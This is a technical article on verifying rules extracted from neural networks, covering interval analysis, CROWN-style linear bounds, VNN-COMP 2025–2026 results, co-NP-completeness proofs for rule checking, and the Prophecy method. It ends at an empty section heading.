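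The result depends on the order in which the search widens the intervals. If it widens the interval for n1 first, that interval reaches 0.6, but the rule then has to keep conditions on n2 and n4.

The other search starts with the most general rules possible, such as "the neuron always fires" and "the neuron never fires". When a rule fails the test, the search splits it into narrower rules that together cover the same cases, and tests those. Halving the range of x three times gives the interval from 0.875 to 1, where the neuron provably always fires. Halving the range twice at the other end gives the interval from 0 to 0.25, where the neuron provably never fires. Over much of the range in between, whether the neuron fires depends on n2 and n4, so the search has to split their ranges as well.

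Thrun also suggests training a decision tree on the network's training data and testing the tree's rules on the network. The 2025 tool *Prophecy* similarly learns its rules first, then passes them to a solver called Marabou.

### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun's 10,000 robot-arm rules came from the first search. The network uses the angles of the arm's five joints to predict where the tip of the arm will be and at what angle it will meet the arm's table. Some joint angles would push the tip into the table, so the rules conclude "safe" or "unsafe" based on the tip's predicted height. Thrun trained the network on 8,192 examples and describes it as having four inputs, five hidden neurons and four outputs. The number of inputs may be a slip, because the rules refer to five joint angles.

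The search drew random joint angles and widened them into a new rule whenever no existing rule covered them. The table gives average results, with coverage measured by volume.

| Number of rules | Average coverage of one rule | Coverage of all rules together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover, on average, more than half of the space, which does not fit these figures.

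One rule covered 17.1% of the space. The search for it started from the joint angles 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, with a lower and an upper limit for each joint. It removed eight of these ten limits, leaving "if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then safe", which is short enough for a person to read and remember.

Most rules are far less useful. Those that grow from points near the boundary between safe and unsafe stay small, because widening them soon includes points of the other class. The boundary is curved, and Thrun points out that no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space up to it. The rules also overlap so much that the volumes of all 10,000 add up to more than 33 times the whole space, and an average covered point lies in about 40 rules. The list proves what the network predicts for most inputs, but it is hardly a readable explanation.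 Thrun doubts that a compact and accurate set of rules exists for every network, and writes that "Neural networks are their own best description".

### What the method loses by treating layers separately

Each linear program covers one pair of neighbouring layers, and only a separate interval for each neuron passes from one pair to the next. Dependencies between neurons are therefore lost unless they narrow an interval.

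A network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, shows how this can hide a true rule. It has three hidden neurons:

- P = x
- Q = y
- R = max(0, 1 − x − y)

Another neuron fires when P + Q + R is above 0.5. Since R is at least 1 − x − y, the sum is at least 1, so the neuron always fires.

Validity interval analysis can't prove this. It assumes that the sum is at most 0.5, so P, Q and R are each at most 0.5. Carrying these bounds back to the inputs limits x and y to at most 0.5 each, with a sum of at least 0.5. After that, the intervals stop narrowing. The first layer has a solution within them, such as x = y = 0.25 with R = 0.5, and the second layer has a different one, such as P = Q = R = 0.1. No single input satisfies both layers, but the method checks each layer separately, so it doesn't detect the contradiction.

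Thrun calls the resulting limits "overly careful" and expects that considering several layers at once would produce more powerful rules, but efficient methods for doing this might no longer be accurate. Each test is also slow because it requires solving many linear programs.

Interval bound propagation takes less computation because it drops the linear programs and the backward phase. It passes intervals forward once, using only the worst-case sum for each neuron, so errors can grow from layer to layer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured these errors in small language-processing networks with two layers of width 64. In normally trained networks, the bounds were 100 to 100,000 times too loose. The bounds could not prove for any text that replacing words with synonyms would leave the prediction unchanged, although this could be true of up to about 50% of texts.

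### Carrying linear bounds through the layers

Current verifiers keep more of the dependencies by describing each neuron with formulas instead of two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version that encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines, which can differ from neuron to neuron.

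For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, there are three cases. If l is at least 0, the activation is simply z. If u is at most 0, the activation is 0. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and its activation lies between

αz and u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find a lower bound for a neuron further on, the verifier replaces each activation with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then does the same for the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain. The result is one weighted sum of the inputs, and finding its smallest value takes only the worst-case test for a single neuron.

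The weighted sum of R is z = 1 − x − y, which lies between −1 and 1, so R is undecided. With α = 1, its lower line is 1 − x − y. The sum P + Q + R is therefore at least x + y + 1 − x − y = 1, which proves the rule. Validity interval analysis could not prove it because it treated P, Q and R as separate intervals, so the inputs could not cancel out.

Zonotopes preserve dependencies similarly, by expressing several activations in terms of shared unknowns. In the four-input example, n1 = 0.5 + 0.5e and n3 = 0.5 − 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Any calculation that uses both neurons can then account for one rising as the other falls.

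Linear bounds are still approximations, because the lines leave a gap around the true activation function, so they can miss true rules too.

### Splitting a rule into cases

To tighten the bounds, verifiers use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. They can split the range of an input, as in Thrun's search from general to specific rules. They can also split on a neuron when the bounds don't settle whether it is on or off, treating each state as a separate case. A rule is proved when it holds in every case.

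Suppose the last neuron in the example gives R twice the weight, so that it fires when P + Q + 2R is above 0.5. The sum is still never below 1. With the same lower line for R as before, however, the bound is 2 − x − y, which falls to 0 when x and y are both 1. Splitting on R solves the problem:

- **R on:** x + y is below 1, so the sum is 2 − x − y, which is above 1.
- **R off:** x + y is at least 1, and the sum is x + y, which is at least 1.

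A better line would also have worked in this small example. With α = 0.5, the lower line for R is half of 1 − x − y, and the bound is exactly 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, searches for good lines and splits when those lines are not enough.

Once every ReLU neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, and linear programming gives an exact answer. Splitting can therefore make a verifier complete for ReLU networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the developers of the verifier PyRAT describe it as complete in this sense, given enough time. That time can be very long, because k undecided neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases, and exact checking is NP-complete in general.

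A verifier can save work by using the conditions that each split adds. When R is off, the proof needs the condition that x + y is at least 1. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses such conditions in two ways. The faster method shrinks each input's interval to the part that is still relevant. That doesn't help here, because x and y can each still take any value from 0 to 1. The slower method completes the proof by calculating the smallest value of x + y under the condition, which is 1.

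The faster method can also assume that the property being proved is false and discard inputs that cannot violate it. This closely resembles Thrun's backward phase, except that the limits come from linear bounds on the whole network. It is also much faster than solving linear programs. In one comparison, a commercial solver took 2.47 seconds per round even when Zhou and colleagues stopped it after ten iterations, while their slower method took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor with similar accuracy. On some problems, the two methods reduced the number of cases by as much as 96%.

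### How far current verifiers reach

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is a good guide to what these programs can prove. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. Wurm defines an extracted rule in the same form. Some tasks are called "if-then" properties, such as those for a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last.

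Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

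The table shows the winner's results on six groups of tasks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
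| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification methods have improved considerably on the collision-avoidance networks, each of which has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. When researchers first tested properties of these networks, single tasks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

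The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. The winner proved every property of the largest network but left more than a third of the transformer tasks unsolved, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, each of which needs its own bounds. The transformer tasks also exclude any that simple linear bounds could prove, so the success rate would be higher on an unfiltered sample.

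Many of the tasks cover only a small region, testing whether slight changes to one image can change its label. For the transformers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. A rule limited to such a region covers almost none of the input space, whereas Thrun's robot-arm rule covers 17.1%. The competition also includes much wider regions, mostly for networks with few inputs. One group of tasks tests whether controllers satisfy safety conditions everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. Three verifiers solved all 12 of these tasks, for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

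For larger language models, some researchers accept a weaker guarantee. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to tiny regions around inputs to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor chosen from experiments. With a factor of 1.5, some false certificates appeared in testing. Raising the factor to 2 left none in 450 checks, but lowered the share of certified cases at one region size from 54% to 40%.

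A method that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers if its program has a bug. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the verifier NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck, though these counts include missing counterexamples. Another entry, SobolBox, reports a property as true when its samples and searches find no violation. It was right about all 60 tasks in one group but gave two wrong answers in another.

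Wrong claims of proof can also go unnoticed. A verifier called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The designers had excluded most tasks with counterexamples, and they warn that this group may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers in other groups, so some of its 200 claimed proofs may be wrong. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but accepting a claim of proof currently means trusting the verifier. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that can be checked too.

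## How hard it is to check a rule exactly

Complete verifiers can take a very long time on some tasks, and better programming is unlikely to change this for every network. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm proved that checking an extracted rule for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

The result covers four types of rules.

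| Rule type | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Intervals for single inputs or outputs, combined with "and", "or" and "not" | If x₁ is between 1 and 2, the output is at least 1 |
| Oblique | Linear inequalities over several inputs or outputs, also called half-spaces | If x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, output 1 is at most output 2 |
| M-of-N | At least, at most or exactly M of N such conditions | If at least 2 of "x₁ > 1", "x₂ > 1" and "x₁ + x₂ < 5" hold, the output is positive |
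| Monotonicity | A comparison of two inputs | If x₁ rises and nothing else changes, the output does not fall |

Every propositional rule is also an oblique rule, and every oblique rule is a 1-of-1 rule. To check a monotonicity rule, one can run two copies of the network side by side and compare their outputs with an oblique rule.

All four types link inputs to outputs. A rule about hidden neurons fits the same scheme if its domain is all activation values, because the layer in the antecedent can serve as the input layer. If the domain is the reachable activations, the earlier layers stay in the problem, and the conditions on hidden neurons are added to the other conditions.

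Before Wurm's paper, Thrun had proved extracted rules with validity interval analysis, and Gopinath and colleagues had proved rules with a solver in 2019, though Wurm reports knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Wurm's paper adds a classification of how hard the checks are.

### What co-NP-complete means

A false rule has a short refutation, which a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the network and the rule. This puts rule checking in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a refutation. No known format gives every true rule a short proof, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

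"Complete" means that rule checking is as hard as any problem in co-NP, because a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into a rule and a network. A checker that was exact and fast on every network would therefore solve all of these problems quickly.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

Wurm's proof of hardness starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Here is a formula with three clauses:

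(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

The network for it uses a small building block, clip(s), which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves everything in between unchanged. ReLUs can compute it as ReLU(ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)). The construction has four steps:

1. Take x, y and z as inputs between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true.
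2. For each variable, compute one value for "true" and one for "false". For x these are clip(2x − 1) and clip(1 − 2x). At most one of them is above zero, and both are zero when x is ½.
3. For each clause, add up the values of its three parts and clip the sum.
4. Add up the clause values, subtract the number of clauses minus one, and apply a ReLU. In the example, the output is ReLU(clause 1 + clause 2 + clause 3 − 2).

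The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1".

| Input (x, y, z) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The input (1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula, so it is a counterexample to the rule. The input (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) is another counterexample, and rounding it gives the same solution. Rounding any counterexample gives a solution, because the output is 1 only if every clause value is 1. Every clause then has at least one part above zero, and rounding the inputs makes that part true. The rule is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution.

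Each of the three clauses excludes one of the eight possible assignments, which leaves five solutions. Adding the five other possible clauses over x, y and z excludes those as well. The output is then 0 for every input, and the rule is true.

For n variables and m clauses, this network needs 6n + 3m + 1 ReLUs, or 28 in the example. The network grows in proportion to the formula, so a fast exact check of the rule would also solve 3SAT quickly, even though the number of assignments doubles with each added variable.

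Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a smaller version with 4n + 2m + 2 ReLUs and uses it in an explicit proof about monotonicity. The proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 and changes the output from g to ReLU(g − t). If the formula has no solution, g is always 0, so the new output is also always 0 and never falls. If the formula has a solution, g reaches 1 there, and raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the new output from 1 to 0, so the rule "if t rises, the output does not fall" is false.

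*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that checking whether a single output stays below a threshold is co-NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer and a rule that covers only a tiny region of inputs. A rule about a single neuron is easier to check because the worst-case test needs only one sum, but describing everything the neuron does can still be hard.

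A complicated antecedent can also make a rule hard to check. For networks whose inputs and activations are all 0 or 1, Wurm (2025) proves that checking propositional rules is hard by using a logic formula as the antecedent and a consequent that is never true. The rule then holds only if no input satisfies the formula, whatever the network computes.

### Why a false rule has a short refutation

The other half of the proof shows that every false rule has a refutation that is quick to check. A counterexample refutes the rule, but its numbers might have too many digits to write down in a reasonable space. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that an earlier proof overlooked this.

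Listing each ReLU's on/off state avoids the problem. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a ReLU with weighted sum z and activation y by two cases: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Each case contains only linear conditions. Wurm's refutation states which case applies to each ReLU and which of the rule's conditions the input and output meet. This leaves only linear equations and inequalities, and in polynomial time linear programming can either find a solution, which is a counterexample to the rule, or show that none exists.

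The two-input network with neurons A, B, C and D has four ReLUs and so 16 on/off patterns. To refute the rule "if A is on, the network predicts class 1", it is enough to name the pattern "A, B and D on, C off". The conditions are:

- A = x₁ − x₂ > 0
- B = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0
- 0.5A − 0.2B ≤ 0, so C = 0
- D = −0.5A + 0.1B ≥ 0

Together they require A to be positive and B to be at least 5A. The input (4, 3), with A = 1 and B = 7, is a solution. C is never larger than D in this pattern, so the network does not predict class 1.

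The argument works only if every condition is linear, and a sigmoid has no linear pieces to choose between. Wurm shows in the 2026 paper that checking monotonicity for sigmoid networks is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which is probably harder than any problem in co-NP. Checking a ReLU network becomes equally hard if a rule must stay true when the weights change slightly, because the conditions then multiply unknown weights by unknown activations.

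### How fixing neurons shortens the check

Proving a rule requires ruling out counterexamples in every activation pattern that the antecedent allows, while a single counterexample is enough to refute it. If the antecedent fixes the states of hidden neurons, there are fewer patterns to rule out.

The condition of the rule "if A is on and B is off, the network predicts class 1" matches 4 of the 16 patterns, one for each combination of C and D. The fixed states exclude all of these except "C on, D off", where the network predicts class 1.

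In general, each ReLU that the antecedent fixes halves the number of activation patterns to check and adds an inequality that may determine whether other neurons are on or off. If the antecedent fixes every ReLU, solving one linear program per rival class shows whether the rule holds. If it fixes only some, checking the rule is still hard in the worst case, because the free neurons can still encode a formula.

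Only some conditions on a neuron fix whether it is on or off. "A is at least 1" means that neuron A is on, but "A is at most 1" allows it to be on or off. An M-of-N condition such as "at least 2 of these 4 neurons are on" doesn't fix the state of any particular neuron, but a verifier can split it into six cases that each fix two neurons as on.

Ladner and colleagues describe a program called ReluSplitter that has the opposite effect. It rewrites a network so that neurons with a settled state become undecided, which makes the same property harder to check without changing what the network computes. In the 2026 verification competition, two verifiers solved all 120 tasks in a group that mixed original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT, which came third overall, left 26 unsolved.

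### Checking a whole set of rules

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules, considered apart from any particular network, is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. A set is consistent if at least one network obeys all its rules. It is exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input.

For a network with one input x, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are together consistent and exhaustive, because only the constant zero function obeys them. The first rule alone is consistent but not exhaustive, because ReLU(x) also obeys it. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" are neither consistent nor exhaustive, because they contradict each other at x = 0 and don't specify the output at x = 2.

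Rules proven for the same network must be consistent, because that network obeys all of them. A consistency check is therefore mainly useful for unproven rules, where a contradiction shows that at least one rule is false. Wurm proves that a set of rules is consistent if its antecedents are a positive distance apart and each consequent is possible on its own.

Without such a condition, deciding consistency is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules when only ReLU networks are considered. The proof again encodes a formula in an antecedent. One rule requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and another requires it to be 1 wherever the formula is true, so they conflict exactly when the formula has a solution. Consistency is easier to check when each antecedent is a single box of intervals and each consequent is a class. Two such rules contradict each other only if their boxes overlap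 and their classes differ, so it is enough to check every pair. For 10,000 rules, that means about 50 million quick comparisons.

Checking exhaustiveness is also co-NP-hard for these three types, even when each rule is a single box. A list of rules that each conclude one class is exhaustive when it has 100% coverage. Each clause of a logical formula can be turned into a rule whose box contains the inputs that make the clause false. For example, "x or y or z" becomes "if x, y and z are all at most ½, predict class 1". The rules then miss an input with values between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so checking whether a long list of boxes leaves a gap is as hard as checking a single rule on a network.

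Monotonicity rules are trivial in both respects. Every constant function obeys all of them, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

Wurm proves a further limit for networks with real-valued outputs. If a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules determines a ReLU network's output for every input, that output must be constant. If the output is not constant, it varies within some small region where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the output values inside that region gives a different network that obeys the same rules.

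Rules can still fully determine a classifier's label. In the small network, "if A > 0.4B, predict class 1" and "if A ≤ 0.4B, predict class 2" do so for every input. These are oblique rules over the first hidden layer. No finite list of boxes could replace them, because the boundary between the classes is slanted.

### What this means for trained networks

No method can be sound, complete and fast for all networks unless every problem in co-NP has a fast solution. Incomplete methods, such as those based on intervals, can still be sound and fast. The result also doesn't establish how often hard cases occur, since the networks in the proof are built from formulas rather than trained.

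Even networks built from formulas can be easy to check if they are small enough. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100 tasks. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties, which fits the difference between refuting a false rule and proving a true one.

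Exact verification is probably still hard for some networks after small random changes to their weights, so the difficulty does not seem to depend on exact values that training would never produce. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) mathematically analyses the effect of adding random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for weights between −1 and 1. If a sound and complete verifier were fast on average over this noise for every starting network, randomised algorithms could quickly solve all problems in NP, including 3SAT, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

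The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or have at least 10% of their clauses violated by every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. Each formula is turned into a network, and the gap between the two kinds' highest outputs grows with the number of clauses, fast enough that the noise almost never changes the answer. The proof works even for networks with one hidden layer. Soltanalian claims only that noise in the weights cannot guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify, not that typical ones are hard.

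Hard cases do occur in trained networks. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Of 60,000 checks of whether small changes to an image could alter its label, 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The unfinished share varied widely even for one architecture trained on the same dataset. It was 14.3% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, and 1.3% for a version trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255.

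## Prophecy: learning rules from activations and proving them with a solver

Exact checks can be slow, so it makes sense to reserve them for rules that are probably true and apply to many inputs. Prophecy finds such rules in a network's recorded activations. Gopinath and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 with conditions that only require neurons to be on or off. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues added threshold conditions, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6".

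### From recorded activations to rules

Prophecy works in six steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations of one layer, either as numbers or as on and off.
2. Label each input with what the rules should conclude, such as the class that the network predicts.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels from the activations. Each branching point tests one neuron.
4. Keep every path that ends in a pure leaf, meaning that all training inputs at the end of the path have the same label. The tests along the path become the antecedent, and the label becomes the consequent.
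5. Rank the rules for each label by their support, the number of training inputs that satisfy the antecedent.
6. Give the solver the rule with the highest support.

Because step 4 discards mixed leaves, every rule has a precision of 100% on the training data, but it can still be false on other inputs. In the table of five inputs to the network with neurons A, B, C and D, B is off for (0, −1) and (1, −1), and the network predicts class 1 for both. Testing B separates the classes better than testing A, so a standard tree learner starts with B and immediately reaches a pure leaf, which gives the rule "if B is off, the network predicts class 1" with a support of 2. But at (−1, −1), which is not in the table, A and B are both off, C and D are both zero, and class 1 does not have the higher score.

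The 2019 method can repair such a rule. When the solver finds a counterexample, the method looks for other neurons in the layer that have the same state for all supporting inputs, and adds those states to the antecedent. A is on for both (0, −1) and (1, −1), so the rule becomes "if A is on and B is off, the network predicts class 1", which is certain. This repair never loses a supporting input, because all of them already meet the new conditions. If the solver still finds a counterexample, the method requires every neuron in the layer to have the state it has for a single supporting input, which can reduce the support drastically. If that fails too, the method discards the rule.

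Learning rules from data keeps the number of solver calls low. Another method in the 2019 paper starts with the on/off states of all neurons for one input and drops conditions as long as the rule remains provable, which takes a solver call for each condition it tries to drop.

### Asking for a counterexample

The 2019 proofs used a solver from *Reluplex* (2017), which extends a standard algorithm for linear programming to networks with ReLU neurons. Prophecy now uses Marabou, which began as a complete rewrite of that solver, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

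Prophecy gives the solver the network, limits on the inputs and activations, and a condition that contradicts the rule. If no values satisfy all of these, the solver has proved the rule.

Proving a rule that concludes one of ten digits takes nine queries, one for each rival digit. For a rule that concludes "5", the solver searches in each query for a permitted input that gives the rival a higher score than "5". The rule is proved only if all nine queries have no solution. If only some have no solution, they still show that those particular rivals can never score higher than "5" in the region.

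### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

The most demanding test in the 2019 paper used one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise drones on avoiding collisions. The network has five possible outputs: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Gopinath and colleagues learned rules for each layer from 384,221 labelled inputs, in an average of 45 seconds per layer. One on/off pattern in the fifth of six hidden layers led to "clear of conflict" for 109,417 inputs. The solver proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes, after two rounds of repair.

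A pattern in a hidden layer covers many separate regions of the input space. By adding the on/off states of earlier neurons, Gopinath and colleagues divided one such pattern into 3,600 narrower rules and proved each in about a minute on average. They then fitted boxes inside the regions these rules cover to get rules about the inputs themselves. The network always outputs "clear of conflict" in one of these boxes, where the other aircraft is stationary at a distance between 29,938 and 60,760, the drone's speed is between 889 and 1,200, and the two angles that describe their positions and headings are within narrow limits.

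A proven pattern can also serve as a halfway point in a longer proof. Suppose the goal is to show that all inputs in some region lead to "clear of conflict". It is enough to prove two statements:

- Every input in the region produces the pattern.
- Whenever the pattern occurs, the network outputs "clear of conflict".

The first proof needs only the layers up to the pattern. The second does not depend on the region, so it can be reused for other regions with the same conclusion.

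Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three safety properties. For the first, all 195 training inputs in the region matched the pattern. To prove that the pattern implies the output, they had to strengthen it by fixing the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. That proof took five minutes, and proving that the region implies the strengthened pattern took another two minutes. A direct proof with the same solver took 31 minutes. Splitting the proof worked because every input in the region puts those 48 neurons into the same states.

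The other two regions were not uniform enough. The pattern matched only 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs in one and 256 of 441 in the other. Gopinath and colleagues therefore used the on/off states that the matching inputs produced in the first five layers to divide the regions into many cases. They checked these cases in parallel, then checked the rest of each region.

| Property | Direct proof | With patterns |
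|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | up to 2 hours 10 minutes per parallel job |
| 3 | about 5 hours | up to 1 hour 30 minutes per parallel job |

The last two comparisons favour the patterns because the figures give the running time of the longest job instead of the total computing time. Solvers have also become much faster since then. In 2025, several verifiers needed less than 20 seconds for typical ACAS Xu properties, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

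Splitting a network at a layer is still useful when the whole problem is too large. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) does this to fit networks onto specialised hardware with limited capacity. The method calculates a box guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network's first part, rather than learning a pattern, and then verifies only the second part. The first half of the proof therefore always succeeds, but the box may include activations that the first part can never produce, and these can cause false alarms in the second half.

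### Two rules for handwritten digits

The 2025 paper's main example is a network that classifies MNIST digits. Two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, feed a layer of 32 neurons, followed by a layer of 10. The table compares a rule for the digit 2 with a rule for the digit 5. Recall is the share of a digit's correctly classified images that satisfy the rule's antecedent.

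| | Rule for 2 | Rule for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 neurons | 10 neurons |
| Conditions | 15 on/off states | 12 thresholds |
| Support (training images) | 917 | 4,332 |
| Test precision | 94.66% | 100% |
| Test recall | 18.44% | 78.18% |
| Rival digits ruled out | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Solver time | 20 minutes | 15 seconds |

The rule for 5 seems better in every respect, and the solver proved it. The rule for 2 is neither proved nor refuted, because the solver ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

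Prophecy learned both rules to identify images that the network classifies correctly. The proof shows only that the network predicts 5, because whether that prediction is correct also depends on the true digit.

This problem is clearer in another example from the paper, a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.192 of the measured value. Because new inputs have no measurements, Gopinath and colleagues replaced correctness with a condition that a solver can check, which is that the prediction is no more than 0.192 below the lowest output for the supporting inputs or above the highest. A proof of this would rule out extreme predictions, but a prediction inside the range could still be wrong.

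### The proved rule is about the output scores

The ten neurons in the rule for 5 are almost certainly the network's ten class scores. They form the last layer before the prediction, there is one for each digit, and the rule's thresholds fit this reading:

- Neuron 5 must be above 2,202.6.
- Neuron 9 must be at most 2,664.
- The other eight neurons must all be below 1,800, with a separate limit for each. Neuron 3 also has a lower limit.

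If these are the class scores, the thresholds alone rule out eight of the nine rivals, because a score below 1,800 cannot beat one above 2,202.6. The exception is 9. Scores of 2,300 for 5 and 2,600 for 9 would satisfy the rule's conditions, but the network would predict 9. The rule therefore does not hold for all activation values, so the proof must depend on additional limits.

The rule also explains very little. It states that the network predicts 5 when the score for 5 is high and the other scores are lower, which is how any classifier of this kind chooses its answer. It does not show which image features lead to a high score for 5. The 15 seconds also do not indicate how long it takes to prove a rule about a hidden layer.

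An independent test of a closely related method suggests that this outcome is common. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained decision trees on several layers of another MNIST network and kept the rule with the highest recall for each digit. For six of the ten digits, the first condition of that rule is a threshold on the digit's own neuron in the last layer. This is unsurprising because a tree learner selects the neurons that best predict the label, and few neurons predict a class better than its own score. The 2019 paper warned that rules from a layer too close to the output can be uninteresting.

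Formica and colleagues did not use a solver, but they measured how well such rules perform on new data. Over the ten digits and four groups of digits, the best rules averaged 99.63% test precision, 60.30% recall and 23.4 conditions per rule. On two other MNIST networks, precision was almost the same and recall was higher, at 76% and 82%. Precision was lower in the original study of the method, averaging 77% for a network that tracks runway lines and 74% for one that detects objects on roads. One runway rule, learned from only five supporting images, had a test precision of zero.

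### How the solver's query differs from the rule

For the rule for 5, Prophecy takes the additional limits from the 4,332 supporting images. It records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and of every neuron in the layer across these images, then passes these ranges to the solver in place of the rule's own thresholds. The ranges lie within those thresholds because all the supporting images satisfy the rule.

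The solver therefore proved a narrower statement than the rule, namely that the network predicts 5 if every pixel and all ten scores are within their recorded ranges. An image with a dark mark in a corner that is blank in all 4,332 supporting images can satisfy all twelve conditions and still fall outside the proof. The test recall of 78.18% is for the learned rule, so the proof covers at most that share of the correctly classified 5s in the test set, and possibly much less.

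The paper's printed formula for the proved rule has its inequality reversed, so it would mean that every rival scores higher than 5. The description of the queries gives the correct direction.

If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy tries again with a smaller region:

| Attempt | Pixels | Activations in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | recorded ranges | recorded ranges |
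| 2 | recorded ranges | exact values from one supporting image |
| 3 | exact values from that image | exact values from that image |

The second attempt is already almost trivial, because all later layers depend only on this one, so fixing its activations also fixes the output. The third attempt amounts to running the network on a single training image. Gopinath and colleagues point out that it is certain to succeed, which ensures that the procedure ends. We therefore learn little from a success unless we know which attempt produced it. The rule for 5 passed on the first attempt, as did the six successful queries for 2.

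The 2019 repair is more informative because it adds on/off conditions instead of exact values. Even when it fixes the on/off state of every neuron in a layer, each neuron that is on can take any positive value, so a proof applies to a whole region of activations. The 2025 procedure could cover more of the cases the rule describes by giving the solver the learned thresholds and using recorded ranges only for neurons that the rule leaves out. The proof would still depend on data for those neurons.

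Most of the difficulty in proving the rule for 2 probably comes from the layers before the 32 neurons. After them, the network only applies an activation function and calculates one weighted sum per class. If the solver used only the recorded ranges of the 32 activations and not the image, the worst-case test for a single neuron could decide each query with one sum. That test presumably fails for 0, 1 and 3. The solver then has to check whether any permitted image can produce the activations that break the rule, which requires working through the convolutional layers.

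### Rules for a large image model

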